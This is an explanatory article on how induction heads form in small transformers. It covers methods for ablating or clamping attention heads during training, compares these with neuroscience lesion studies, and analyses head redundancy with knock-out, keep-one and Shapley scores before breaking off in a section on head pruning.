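# Ablating attention heads during training: how induction heads form in small transformers and why they are redundant

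## Attention heads, induction circuits and the sudden onset of in-context learning

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current item in the input and copies whatever followed it. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. The rule also works for pairs that never occurred together in the training data, so the network can use information in the input to solve a task without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL).

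Induction heads have become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them as a case study for feature extraction, circuits and learning dynamics. It is still puzzling why induction heads appear abruptly in training, and why a network usually forms several when one would seem to be enough.

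### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This is the initial state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. Because the stream has many dimensions, different components can write to different subspaces of it without interfering with each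 other.

In each layer of a standard transformer, attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Much of the work on induction heads uses attention-only models, which are far easier to analyze mathematically. Removing the MLPs is a drastic simplification, since they hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

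The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. An attention head is a unit that decides which earlier positions a token reads from and copies information from them. Each head has four matrices of learned weights. From the residual-stream vector *x* at a position, the first three compute a query (what this position matches against), a key (what it offers for matching) and a value (what it passes on). The fourth, the output matrix, writes the result back into the stream. For position *i*, the head's output is

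$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\big[(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big]$$

The dot product between the query at *i* and the key at *j* measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. (Implementations also divide the dot product by the square root of the key's length, which Elhage and colleagues leave out.) The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. An experimenter can therefore hold one fixed and change the other.

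### The sequence "A 0 B 1 A"

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), the central study of how these circuits form, uses the example sequence "A 0 B 1 A". A and B stand for items, 0 and 1 stand for their labels, and the correct continuation is 0.

A single attention layer cannot get this right by induction. The last A has to attend to the 0 because an A came before it, but in the first layer the vector at that position represents only the 0, not the token before it. A one-layer model can copy, and Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in theirs did so to a significant degree. However, it copies tokens that plausibly follow the current one according to the statistics of its training data, which does not help when the pairing is new.

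With two layers the problem goes away. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into the current position:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | 0 | preceded by A |
| 3 | B | preceded by 0 |
| 4 | 1 | preceded by B |
| 5 | A | preceded by 1 |

Position 2 now holds both "0" and "preceded by A". In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from only the "preceded by" information at earlier positions. The query matches the key at position 2 but not the one at position 4, so most of the attention goes to position 2. The value matrix extracts the 0 from position 2, and the output matrix writes it into the residual stream at position 5 in a form that raises the logit of 0.

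Singh and colleagues found that the marks on the items do not reliably form in their networks, because the task requires only the marks on the two labels. They measure the matching step by induction strength, which is the attention from position 5 to position 2 (the correct label) minus the attention from position 5 to position 4 (the incorrect one).

An induction circuit consists of a previous-token head and an induction head linked by K-composition, in which the earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys. This in effect shifts the keys one place along, so a search for A lands on the token after A. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output feeds the later head's queries. In V-composition, it feeds the later head's values, so the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved once, and the pair acts like a single extra head with its own attention pattern. The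 minimal induction circuit needs only K-composition.

### How researchers found the circuit

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published the first description of induction heads in December 2021, as part of their work on reverse-engineering a two-layer attention-only model. They measured how strongly the query, key and value weights of each second-layer head read from the output of each first-layer head. One first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, stood out because it fed the keys of several second-layer heads. Those second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next.

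"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested the idea by running the model on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help predict the next token. The heads still attended to the right places. The paper also examined the weights directly. A matrix that maps each token to itself, as both matching and copying require, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the matching and copying matrices of every induction head did. According to a later correction, a software bug had hidden some of the composition between heads. The corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the link to the previous-token head remains. This model, the first to be dissected, already had more than one induction head.

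In a March 2022 follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked 34 transformers during training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Reading the circuit off the weights is impractical at that size, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss (the model's prediction error) is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

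Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together in every model with more than one layer. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed and the measure of in-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed. Over 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in this window, which covers perhaps 1–2% of training in the large models. The loss curve has a bump at the same point, where loss fell faster than before or after. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

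Changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", which an induction head would predict again.

### What the evidence could and could not establish

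Coincidence in time is only weak evidence of cause, and ablation is a stronger test. It replaces a head's output with something that carries no information about the current input, then measures how much worse the network performs. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many inputs; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on another input, drawn at random. A head's output has a constant part and a part that varies with the input, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The later layers trained with the constant part in place, so removing it can disrupt them even when the head is irrelevant to the task. For this reason, *Extracting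 Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) found that resampling usually caused the largest drop in performance. Results can also depend on where the ablation is applied. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, compares zeroing a head before and after the output matrix has mixed all the heads together, and finds the two sets of results essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057).

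Olsson and colleagues zero-ablated one head at a time in their small models. They held all attention patterns at their values from an intact run, so removing a head could not change where later heads attended. This isolates what each head contributes through the information it copies, but it excludes the main effect of a previous-token head, which is to shape a later head's attention pattern.

In small attention-only models, ablation gave clear causal evidence that induction heads supplied almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablation also showed that induction heads contribute in small models with MLPs, but the evidence that they supply most of the in-context learning is weaker there, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads and ablating one head at a time does not isolate each head's contribution. In one six-layer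 model, removing a particular induction head had the opposite effect on the measure of in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues could not explain. As a further check, they altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction, and in-context learning then appeared in one-layer models too.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for the large models. The compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size, and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model were saved, compared with 200 for the small ones. The evidence for large models is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, along with some suggestive examples. One head in a 40-layer model met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens and also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and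 German. Such examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the phase change may be the point at which layers first learn to work together through the residual stream. Induction heads would then be only one of several products of that change, and the others might account for much of the in-context learning. Their measure of in-context learning also stays near 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes, yet the same gain is probably harder to achieve for a large model that already predicts the 50th token well. The measure can therefore stay flat even if new mechanisms form later in training.

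An independent replication largely supported the basic description of the circuit. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had replaced the learned attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, a simple match-and-attend rule avoided only about 65%. Letting it also match on the two preceding tokens added another 10%.

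### Why several heads, and why so suddenly

These findings did not explain why a model has several induction heads if one can match and copy. Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find out, as Olsson and colleagues recognised, because when two heads do similar work, removing either one may have little effect. A small effect could therefore mean that a head is idle or that another head duplicates it.

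Researchers also did not know whether induction heads depend on one another. A second induction head might need the first in order to form, or the two might form in parallel and compete to perform the same function. Several induction heads might share one previous-token head, as in the model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, or each might have its own.

The sudden onset was also puzzling. A common explanation was that neither half of the circuit lowers the loss without the other, so no change is visible until both are in place. This is plausible, but it doesn't identify which parts of the circuit form early and which ones delay the rest. Singh and colleagues later traced the sudden drop in loss to three interacting subcircuits.

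Researchers cannot answer such questions from snapshots of an ordinary training run, because everything in the network changes at once. Singh and colleagues therefore switched heads off or held chosen activations fixed while the rest of the network learned.

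## How a head is switched off or fixed while the network trains

Each experiment that switches a head off for a whole training run requires training a new network, so the model must be small and the task simple. Singh and colleagues chose a setup in which an ordinary run takes about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

### The few-shot task

Each sequence contains two images with their labels, followed by a third image, the query. The query belongs to the same class as one of the first two images, and the network has to predict its label. The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,600 classes of handwritten characters with 20 examples of each. Most of the experiments use only 50 classes and one image per class, so the query is an exact copy of one of the first two images. A fixed image-recognition network turns each image into a vector, and the transformer learns a vector for each of the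 five possible labels.

The labels are random in every sequence. A character with label 3 in one sequence may have label 0 in the next, so remembering which label went with which character doesn't help. The network can get the answer only from the two pairs in the context.

There are 1,225 ways to pick two classes out of 50 and ten ways to pick two labels out of five. Singh and colleagues keep two of the ten label pairs for testing. Each remaining combination allows eight arrangements, because either image can come first, the labels can go either way round, and either image can be the query:

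$$\binom{50}{2}\times 0.8\binom{5}{2}\times 2^3 = 1225\times 8\times 8 = 78{,}400$$

An ordinary run of a million sequences repeats each of the 78,400 training sequences about 13 times, so a network could in principle memorise some of them. Two test sets check for this. One uses 100 classes that never appear in training, so the network has to match characters it has never seen. The other uses the two label pairs kept for testing. The network has seen all five labels in training, but never in these pairings, so a good result means it copies whichever label it finds and hasn't learned a separate rule for each pair.

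The transformer has two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and its residual stream has 64 dimensions. Only the prediction at the query counts towards the loss. The model includes LayerNorm, a rescaling step before each layer that interpretability researchers often leave out because it complicates the algebra. Singh and colleagues could keep it because they intervene on activations and don't need to work out the circuit from the weights.

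With nothing switched off, accuracy first levels off at about 50%, while the network puts roughly equal weight on the two labels in the context. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%. Accuracy then rises to 99.99% in the phase change, and the network also does well on both test sets. The task is much more regular than language, since every sequence has the same length and the answer is always in one of two positions.

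### Replacing activations during training

The method is inspired by optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off in a living animal. The equivalent in a neural network is to overwrite an activation, which is any value the network computes between input and output.

Singh and colleagues wrote their model so that a forward pass (one run from input to output) can return every activation, including each head's attention pattern and output. The forward pass also accepts two extra inputs of the same shape. The cache holds replacement values, and the mask marks which of them to use. Where the mask is on, the later computations receive the value from the cache. Everywhere else the network computes the activation as usual. In outline:

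```
forward(model, tokens, cache, mask):
    for each activation a, in order of computation:
        if mask[a] is on:  value[a] = cache[a]
        else:              value[a] = compute a from earlier values
    return the logits

# Option 1: switch off head h in layer n
mask[n, h, output]  = on
cache[n, h, output] = 0

# Option 2: make head h always attend to the preceding token
mask[n, h, pattern]  = on
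cache[n, h, pattern] = 1 at the preceding position, 0 elsewhere

# Training with either option in place
for each batch:
    logits = forward(model, batch, cache, mask)
    loss   = error at the query
    adjust the weights along the gradient of the loss
```

Unlike an ordinary ablation of a trained network, fixing part of a head during training also affects which weights learn. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with that weight. A fixed replacement value is a constant, so no gradient passes through it to the weights that normally produce it. If the head's output is fixed at zero, all four of its matrices keep their random starting values, and the rest of the network learns as if the head did not exist. If only the attention pattern is fixed, the query and key matrices stop learning, but the value and output matrices continue because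 they still affect the loss. Singh and colleagues use "clamping" to mean holding an activation at a chosen value throughout training while gradients still reach the other parts of the network.

Replacement values can also depend on the input. For example, to make a second-layer head attend perfectly to the correct label, the cache must contain a different attention pattern for each sequence. Some interventions need two forward passes, such as the ablation Olsson and colleagues used, which holds all attention patterns at their intact values. The first pass records the patterns, and the second removes the head and uses the recorded patterns.

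Many interpretability tools rely on hooks, which are functions attached to part of a network to intercept its output. At the time, hooks did not work with the compiler in PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks. Singh and colleagues used JAX, a different system, and compiled their code. Without compilation, each seven-minute run would have taken about 330 minutes.

A hook on the whole attention layer also acts too late to isolate one head, because the output matrix has already mixed the heads together. In the copying task of *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the five most important heads found by zeroing after the mixing were all different from the five found by zeroing before it. The cache avoids this problem because it stores each head's output separately.

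Setting a head to zero is less disruptive during training than in a finished model, where *Thinking Sparks!* uses it as a deliberately aggressive test. If the head is off from the first training step, later layers never receive the constant part of its output, so they don't learn to rely on it.

### Why fixing the weights is a poor substitute

A simpler way to hold part of a network fixed would be to copy weights from a trained network and freeze them. For example, one could give a new network a working previous-token head by copying in a trained first layer and training only the second. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that the result depended heavily on which network the first layer came from.

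The reason is that a head can write the same information into the residual stream in many different ways. The strength of a match depends on the previous-token head's output matrix and the induction head's key matrix, but only through their product. If *R* is any rotation, then

$$\big(W_K^{(2)}R^{-1}\big)\big(R\,W_O^{(1)}\big) = W_K^{(2)}W_O^{(1)}$$

where the raised numbers give the layer. (The formula ignores LayerNorm.) Two networks can therefore have the same circuit but store the information about the preceding token in different subspaces. A second layer that reads from one subspace will not find what a first layer has written to another.

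Singh and colleagues trained networks from three random starts, and all three formed induction circuits. They then took the second layer's starting weights from one of these starts and trained that layer on top of each finished first layer in turn. All three first layers already performed the previous-token step, but learning was much faster with the one from the same random start. That first layer had trained alongside the same second-layer starting weights, so the two presumably already fitted together. With the other first layers, the second layer had to find the right subspaces first. The speed of learning in such an experiment therefore depends partly on how well the two layers happen to fit.

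Fixing an attention pattern avoids this problem. A pattern specifies positions, so "attend to the preceding token" means the same thing in every network, even if the networks use different subspaces. But researchers can only clamp a computation that they can express as a set of activations. Clamps can also have side effects. When researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the preceding token, the network learned much more slowly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

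Theoretical work can fix weights more safely. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) studies how two-layer transformers represent induction heads on Markov chains, sequences in which each item depends only on a fixed number of preceding items. To simplify the analysis of learning, it keeps most parameters at their optimal values and studies the few that remain. This works because the analysis, unlike ordinary training, specifies in advance which coordinates hold which information.

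### Silencing a part and growing up without it

The question of whether a head matters can mean at least three different things. Ablating the head after training shows what the finished network uses it for. A progress measure, computed on saved checkpoints of an ordinary run, shows how a component develops. Ablating the head throughout training shows what the network learns without it. These answers can differ, yet researchers often rely on ablation after training to infer what the network would have learned without the head.

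Researchers typically infer whether a head is necessary from the effect of ablating it, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, applies this reasoning at two points in the training of one model. At the later checkpoint, removing four first-layer heads together cut accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had almost no effect. Removing only one of the important four left accuracy between 60% and 83%. This is good evidence that the model relies on those four heads as a group at that checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether other heads would have taken over if those four had been missing from the start.

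Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small region of the zebra finch brain. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that probably generates the timing of the bird's song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug in five adult birds, the song broke down into unstructured sounds like those of young birds. When they destroyed Nif, also in five birds, the birds were singing again two days later, much as they had before.

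Practice cannot explain the recovery, because the lesioned birds had not sung in the meantime. Recordings from birds with a lesion on one side of the brain suggest that HVC itself recovered. Its spontaneous activity fell sharply as soon as Nif was gone, then recovered over several hours. By the second day the song was reliably back to its earlier form, and so was the activity pattern that accompanied it. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input. A researcher who had only silenced Nif would have wrongly concluded that the song depended on information from it.

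*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) applies this case to attention heads. It distinguishes a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the computation it performs). An ablation can establish that a head is relevant, but the measured effect also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. In self-repair, later components change their output when a head is missing, which offsets part of the damage without further training. Other reactions increase the damage, as they did in the birds.

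When a head is ablated in a trained network, the weights stay the same, so later layers disrupted by the missing input cannot adjust. The effect of the ablation may therefore overstate how much information the head provides.

The comparison is imperfect because the birds had already learned their song when they lost Nif. Their case is closest to ablating a head in a trained network and then continuing training. Training-time ablation is more like raising a bird without Nif from the beginning, which Otchy and colleagues did not do.

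An experiment on mice comes closer in one respect. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) used light to silence the primary visual cortex of 13 mice while the animals tried to detect faint patterns. At first, they silenced it on a third of the trials, which severely reduced performance on those trials. They then silenced it for whole sessions, six days in a row, and the mice recovered most of their ability by the first full day. The deficit came back when the researchers returned to occasional silencing.

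The recovered mice did not cope better with occasional silencing, nor did they start each full session badly and improve as it went on. One or the other would be expected if other brain areas had simply readjusted to the loss, as HVC did in the finches. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task, and that other areas can replace it when it is unavailable.

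Likewise, if a network trained without a particular head does well, that head is dispensable, but it may still contribute most to the network's performance in an ordinary run. Singh and colleagues found that a network with only one active head in its second layer still learns the few-shot task, whichever head that is. This doesn't show how the heads divide the task when all eight are available, so they also ablated heads in the trained network. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, warn that such experiments are especially hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

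### Why progress measures remain correlational

Induction strength plotted over training is a simple progress measure. Others involve an ablation at every checkpoint. Singh and colleagues, for example, removed the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values intact. Early in training this increased the loss, but by the end it made almost no difference, because the first-layer heads now contributed to the answer only through the second layer.

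Each of these ablations shows cause and effect within one checkpoint. But the checkpoints all come from a single ordinary training run, so if two quantities rise at the same time, either may have caused the other, or both may have depended on something else.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model that has to learn three vectors, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product must match a target. To gauge how hard *a* is to learn, we could use either of two progress measures: the angle between *a* and its correct value, or the loss that remains when we set *b* and *c* to their correct values at each checkpoint. Both measures stay flat for a long time and then change abruptly, which suggests that *a* is hard to learn and that the model learns it suddenly.

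*a* is easy to learn, but its gradient is proportional to the current values of *b* and *c*, so it hardly moves while those are close to zero. Both progress measures include this delay, which makes it look like a property of *a*. Correcting *b* and *c* at each checkpoint doesn't remove the delay, because *a* was already trained with the wrong values. Clamping *b* and *c* to their correct values from the start of training lets *a* improve quickly, and the loss falls along a smooth curve.

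Singh and colleagues took each checkpoint of an ordinary transformer training run, gave a second-layer head a perfect attention pattern and measured the remaining loss, which depends on how well the network copies. They repeated this with a perfect previous-token pattern in the first layer, which leaves the rest of the circuit to be learned. These measurements correctly showed that copying develops earlier, but both loss curves dropped abruptly. When the same patterns were clamped throughout training, copying improved smoothly and only the other curve still dropped abruptly. The checkpoint measurements did not reveal this difference, which matters because an abrupt drop that remains under clamping suggests that the parts still being learned are delaying each other.

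Progress measures are much easier to apply, however, because they need only saved checkpoints and forward passes, while clamping also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients. Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration as a progress measure. Ordinary training also needs the backward pass, so clamping does not triple the compute needed for training. Clamped networks converge after fewer sequences, so in these experiments they took less time to train than the seven-minute ordinary runs, even though some clamps need more than one forward pass.

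Clamping is harder in large language models. Developers often don't disclose the training data even when they release the weights, so outsiders can study checkpoints but cannot repeat the training with part of the network clamped. Singh and colleagues hope that isolated subcircuits will also develop quickly in large models, which would make clamping practical, but they tested only two-layer networks.

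### Changing the architecture or the loss instead

Researchers had intervened in training before, by less direct means. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They gave each head *h* a learned number α and used it to mix the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. When the weight is close to 0, the head matches against the preceding token but still copies from the current position, as an induction head requires. These "smeared keys" make the previous-token head unnecessary. With them, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and sooner in models with two or more layers.

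The earlier onset is the more informative result. It suggests that in-context learning is delayed in a normal model partly because information about the preceding token isn't available at first. But every head can use the smeared keys in any way that lowers the loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate one step of the circuit. Clamping a single previous-token pattern is more specific and leaves the architecture unchanged. Olsson and colleagues interpret their result cautiously for large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

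Another option is to change what the network is rewarded for. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads come to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the adjective that belongs to a noun. This behaviour appears abruptly during training, as the loss falls steeply, and BERT's handling of grammar improves soon after.

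Chen and colleagues doubted that ablating a trained model could show whether this kind of attention is needed for learning grammar. A structure might develop early and then become vestigial, like the human tailbone, while other parts of the network remain so entangled with it that removing it still does damage. They therefore added a term to the loss during training:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

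The first part is the usual loss for predicting hidden words. *D* is the set of words that depend grammatically on word *i*, and γ is the largest attention weight between word *i* and a given word in *D*. A positive λ penalises attention to grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and BLiMP tests whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one.

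| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising this attention throughout training harmed the model's grammar, which supports the view that the model needs it to learn grammar well. The brief early penalty slightly lowered the loss, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that the early penalty gives the model time to learn another useful strategy that grammatical attention normally displaces.

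The penalty's effect also depended on when it was lifted, which ablating a finished BERT could not have shown. Under a continuous penalty, the alternative strategy emerged at around 6,000 steps. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during that transition. When the penalty lasted longer, the usual jump in grammatical attention never appeared.

A penalty is less precise than a clamp, however. A clamp lets the experimenter choose exactly which head to fix and at what value. A penalty only discourages a kind of attention, and the network can still use some of it if the benefit outweighs the penalty. The penalty also affects the whole model, so the damage to grammar could partly come from losing other uses of the same attention. But Chen and colleagues could apply their penalty to a full-size BERT trained on Wikipedia and books, while Singh and colleagues developed clamping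 on a model with 16 heads and a vocabulary of five labels.

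## What removing heads from the trained network shows about redundancy

While an ordinary run is stuck at 50% accuracy, its loss is log 2 (about 0.69 nats), the loss from assigning probability one half to each of the two labels in the context. Assigning equal probability to all five labels would give a loss of log 5 (about 1.61 nats). During the phase change, the loss drops almost to zero and accuracy rises to 99.99%.

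Singh and colleagues, who published the study at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, tracked the induction strength of each second-layer head during this run. As the loss falls, all eight heads come to behave like induction heads to some degree. Head 3 (heads are numbered 0 to 7) emerges first and ends up strongest. The others, from strongest to weakest, are heads 1, 2, 7, 5, 0, 4 and 6. The second layer supplies the answer, since cutting the first layer's direct route to the output lowers the trained network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But the network may not need all eight second-layer heads.

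### Two ablations with opposite results

Knock-out ablation switches off one head and leaves the others on to test whether that head is necessary. In the trained network, knocking out any second-layer head except Head 3 has almost no effect on accuracy. Knocking out Head 3 also lowers accuracy only a little, although the paper gives two slightly different figures. The decrease is 1% according to a caption, while the remaining accuracy is around 98% according to the main text.

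Keep-one ablation switches off all but one head in a layer to test whether that head is sufficient. The table lists the heads in order of induction strength. For the last column, Singh and colleagues also gave the remaining head a perfect attention pattern, so any errors left come from copying. The figures for Head 3 come from its error counts of 1,553 and 58 out of 78,400 sequences.

| Only second-layer head left on | Accuracy | Accuracy with a perfect attention pattern |
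|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.02% | 99.93% |
| 1 | 76.51% | 82.80% |
| 2 | 75.12% | 82.73% |
| 7 | 58.85% | 70.70% |
| 5 | 64.65% | 65.42% |
| 0 | 40.32% | 50.01% |
| 4 | 42.85% | 62.10% |
| 6 | 29.16% | 28.46% |

Either head 3 alone or the other seven heads together can do nearly the whole task. Using only the knock-out test would have made those seven heads look idle. Keep-one accuracy also follows induction strength closely, with only two pairs of neighbouring heads out of order. This relationship held across 40 heads when the researchers repeated the experiment from five random starts.

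The last column shows that weak matching only partly explains why a single head scores low. Head 4 gains 19 points from a perfect attention pattern, but Head 6 gains nothing, so its copying must be poor. The low scores may also understate what the weaker heads contribute in the intact network, because switching off seven heads at once removes the constant part of their outputs, which was always present while the remaining head was being trained.

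Singh and colleagues also started with only Head 3 on, then switched on the other heads in order of strength. The loss fell with each head they added. When they left Head 3 off and started with Head 1, the loss began higher but still fell with each added head.

Accuracy doesn't reflect most of this improvement because it measures only whether the correct label gets the highest score. Suppose only two labels compete. If one head gives the correct label a lead of 4 logits, that label's probability is 98.2% and the loss is 0.018. A second head that adds another 4 logits raises the probability to 99.97% and cuts the loss to 0.0003, but doesn't change the accuracy.

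This is additive redundancy, meaning that several heads do the same job at once and together contribute more than the task needs. "Additive" refers to the heads' contributions to the output, not to the drops in accuracy from removing each head alone. Those drops sum to perhaps two percentage points across all eight heads, whereas a network with no second-layer heads could not perform induction at all.

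The redundancy also appeared without dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units at each step, which makes a network less dependent on any one of them. Dropout therefore cannot explain the duplicate heads here, though it may encourage redundancy in other models.

### What each score measures

As an invented example, suppose a layer has three heads, and any one of them can solve the task alone. Performance is 1 if the network solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Removing any one head leaves performance at 1, so each head scores 0 in the test that knocks out one head at a time. Performance is also 1 when only one head is kept, so each head scores 1 in the test that keeps one head at a time. The scores add up to 0 in one test and 3 in the other, and neither total matches the network's performance of 1.

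The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, divides this performance among the heads. Starting with all heads off, we switch them on one at a time and record how much each one improves performance. We then average each head's improvement over every possible order. In the example, whichever head comes first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each head comes first in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3.

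*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) gives the general formula, which for a layer of *n* heads amounts to:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\bar{\Delta}_k(i)$$

Here Δ̄ₖ is the average gain in performance from switching on head *i* when *k* of the other heads are already on. Keep-one ablation measures the term for *k* = 0, if we compare it with a layer that has no heads on. Knock-out ablation measures the term for *k* = *n* − 1, where all the other heads are on. Each of these terms has a weight of 1/*n*, and the remaining weight goes to the terms in between.

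The three numbers answer different questions. A knock-out score tells us how much the network would lose if this head failed and the others kept working. A keep-one score tells us what the head can do alone. The Shapley value gives the head's share of the credit, but it doesn't show how the heads work together. If the task required all three heads, each would again score 1/3:

| How the three heads combine | Knock-out | Keep-one | Shapley value |
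|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three are required | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Each supplies a third of the performance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates, and tests how well three automated circuit-finding methods recover them in a toy model with two heads. When the methods removed parts from an intact network, they found both heads of an AND gate but at most one head of an OR gate. When they restored parts to an ablated network, they found both heads of an OR gate but could miss part of an AND gate. These differences are a good reason to run both tests. Judged by accuracy, the second layer in Singh and colleagues' network is closest to an OR gate, but its steadily falling loss looks more like an ADDER.

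Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every head. Singh and colleagues would have needed only 256 evaluations to test every combination in their second layer, but they report only the two ablations and the two sequences of added heads. For larger models, researchers use shortcuts that can miss redundancy. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) samples random orders and stops measuring once fewer than half the heads remain. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, considers heads only singly and in pairs. Both shortcuts would score every head in the three-head example at 0. The sampling would stop before the last head is removed, and the pairwise calculation would give 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 because it leaves out the 1/3 that comes from all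 three heads together.

### Head pruning in larger models

Keep-one ablation comes from research on pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested a translation model with 16 heads per layer and a version of BERT with 12. They first removed heads one at a time. In the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source text, only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in half of those cases the translations improved.

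They then kept only the best head in one layer at a time. This had little effect on performance in most layers, and none of the changes in BERT was significant. The clear exception was the translation model's last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which brings information from the source text into the part of the model that generates the translation. With only one head in that layer, the model's score on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by more than 13 points from about 36. Removing a single head from a layer, or keeping only one, can therefore understate how much a model depends on having several heads in other layers.

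Redundancy within each layer also doesn't mean that a model can lose most of its heads at once. When Michel and colleagues pruned across all layers, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance suffered noticeably. Beyond that it dropped sharply. They ranked the heads by how sensitive the loss was to each one:

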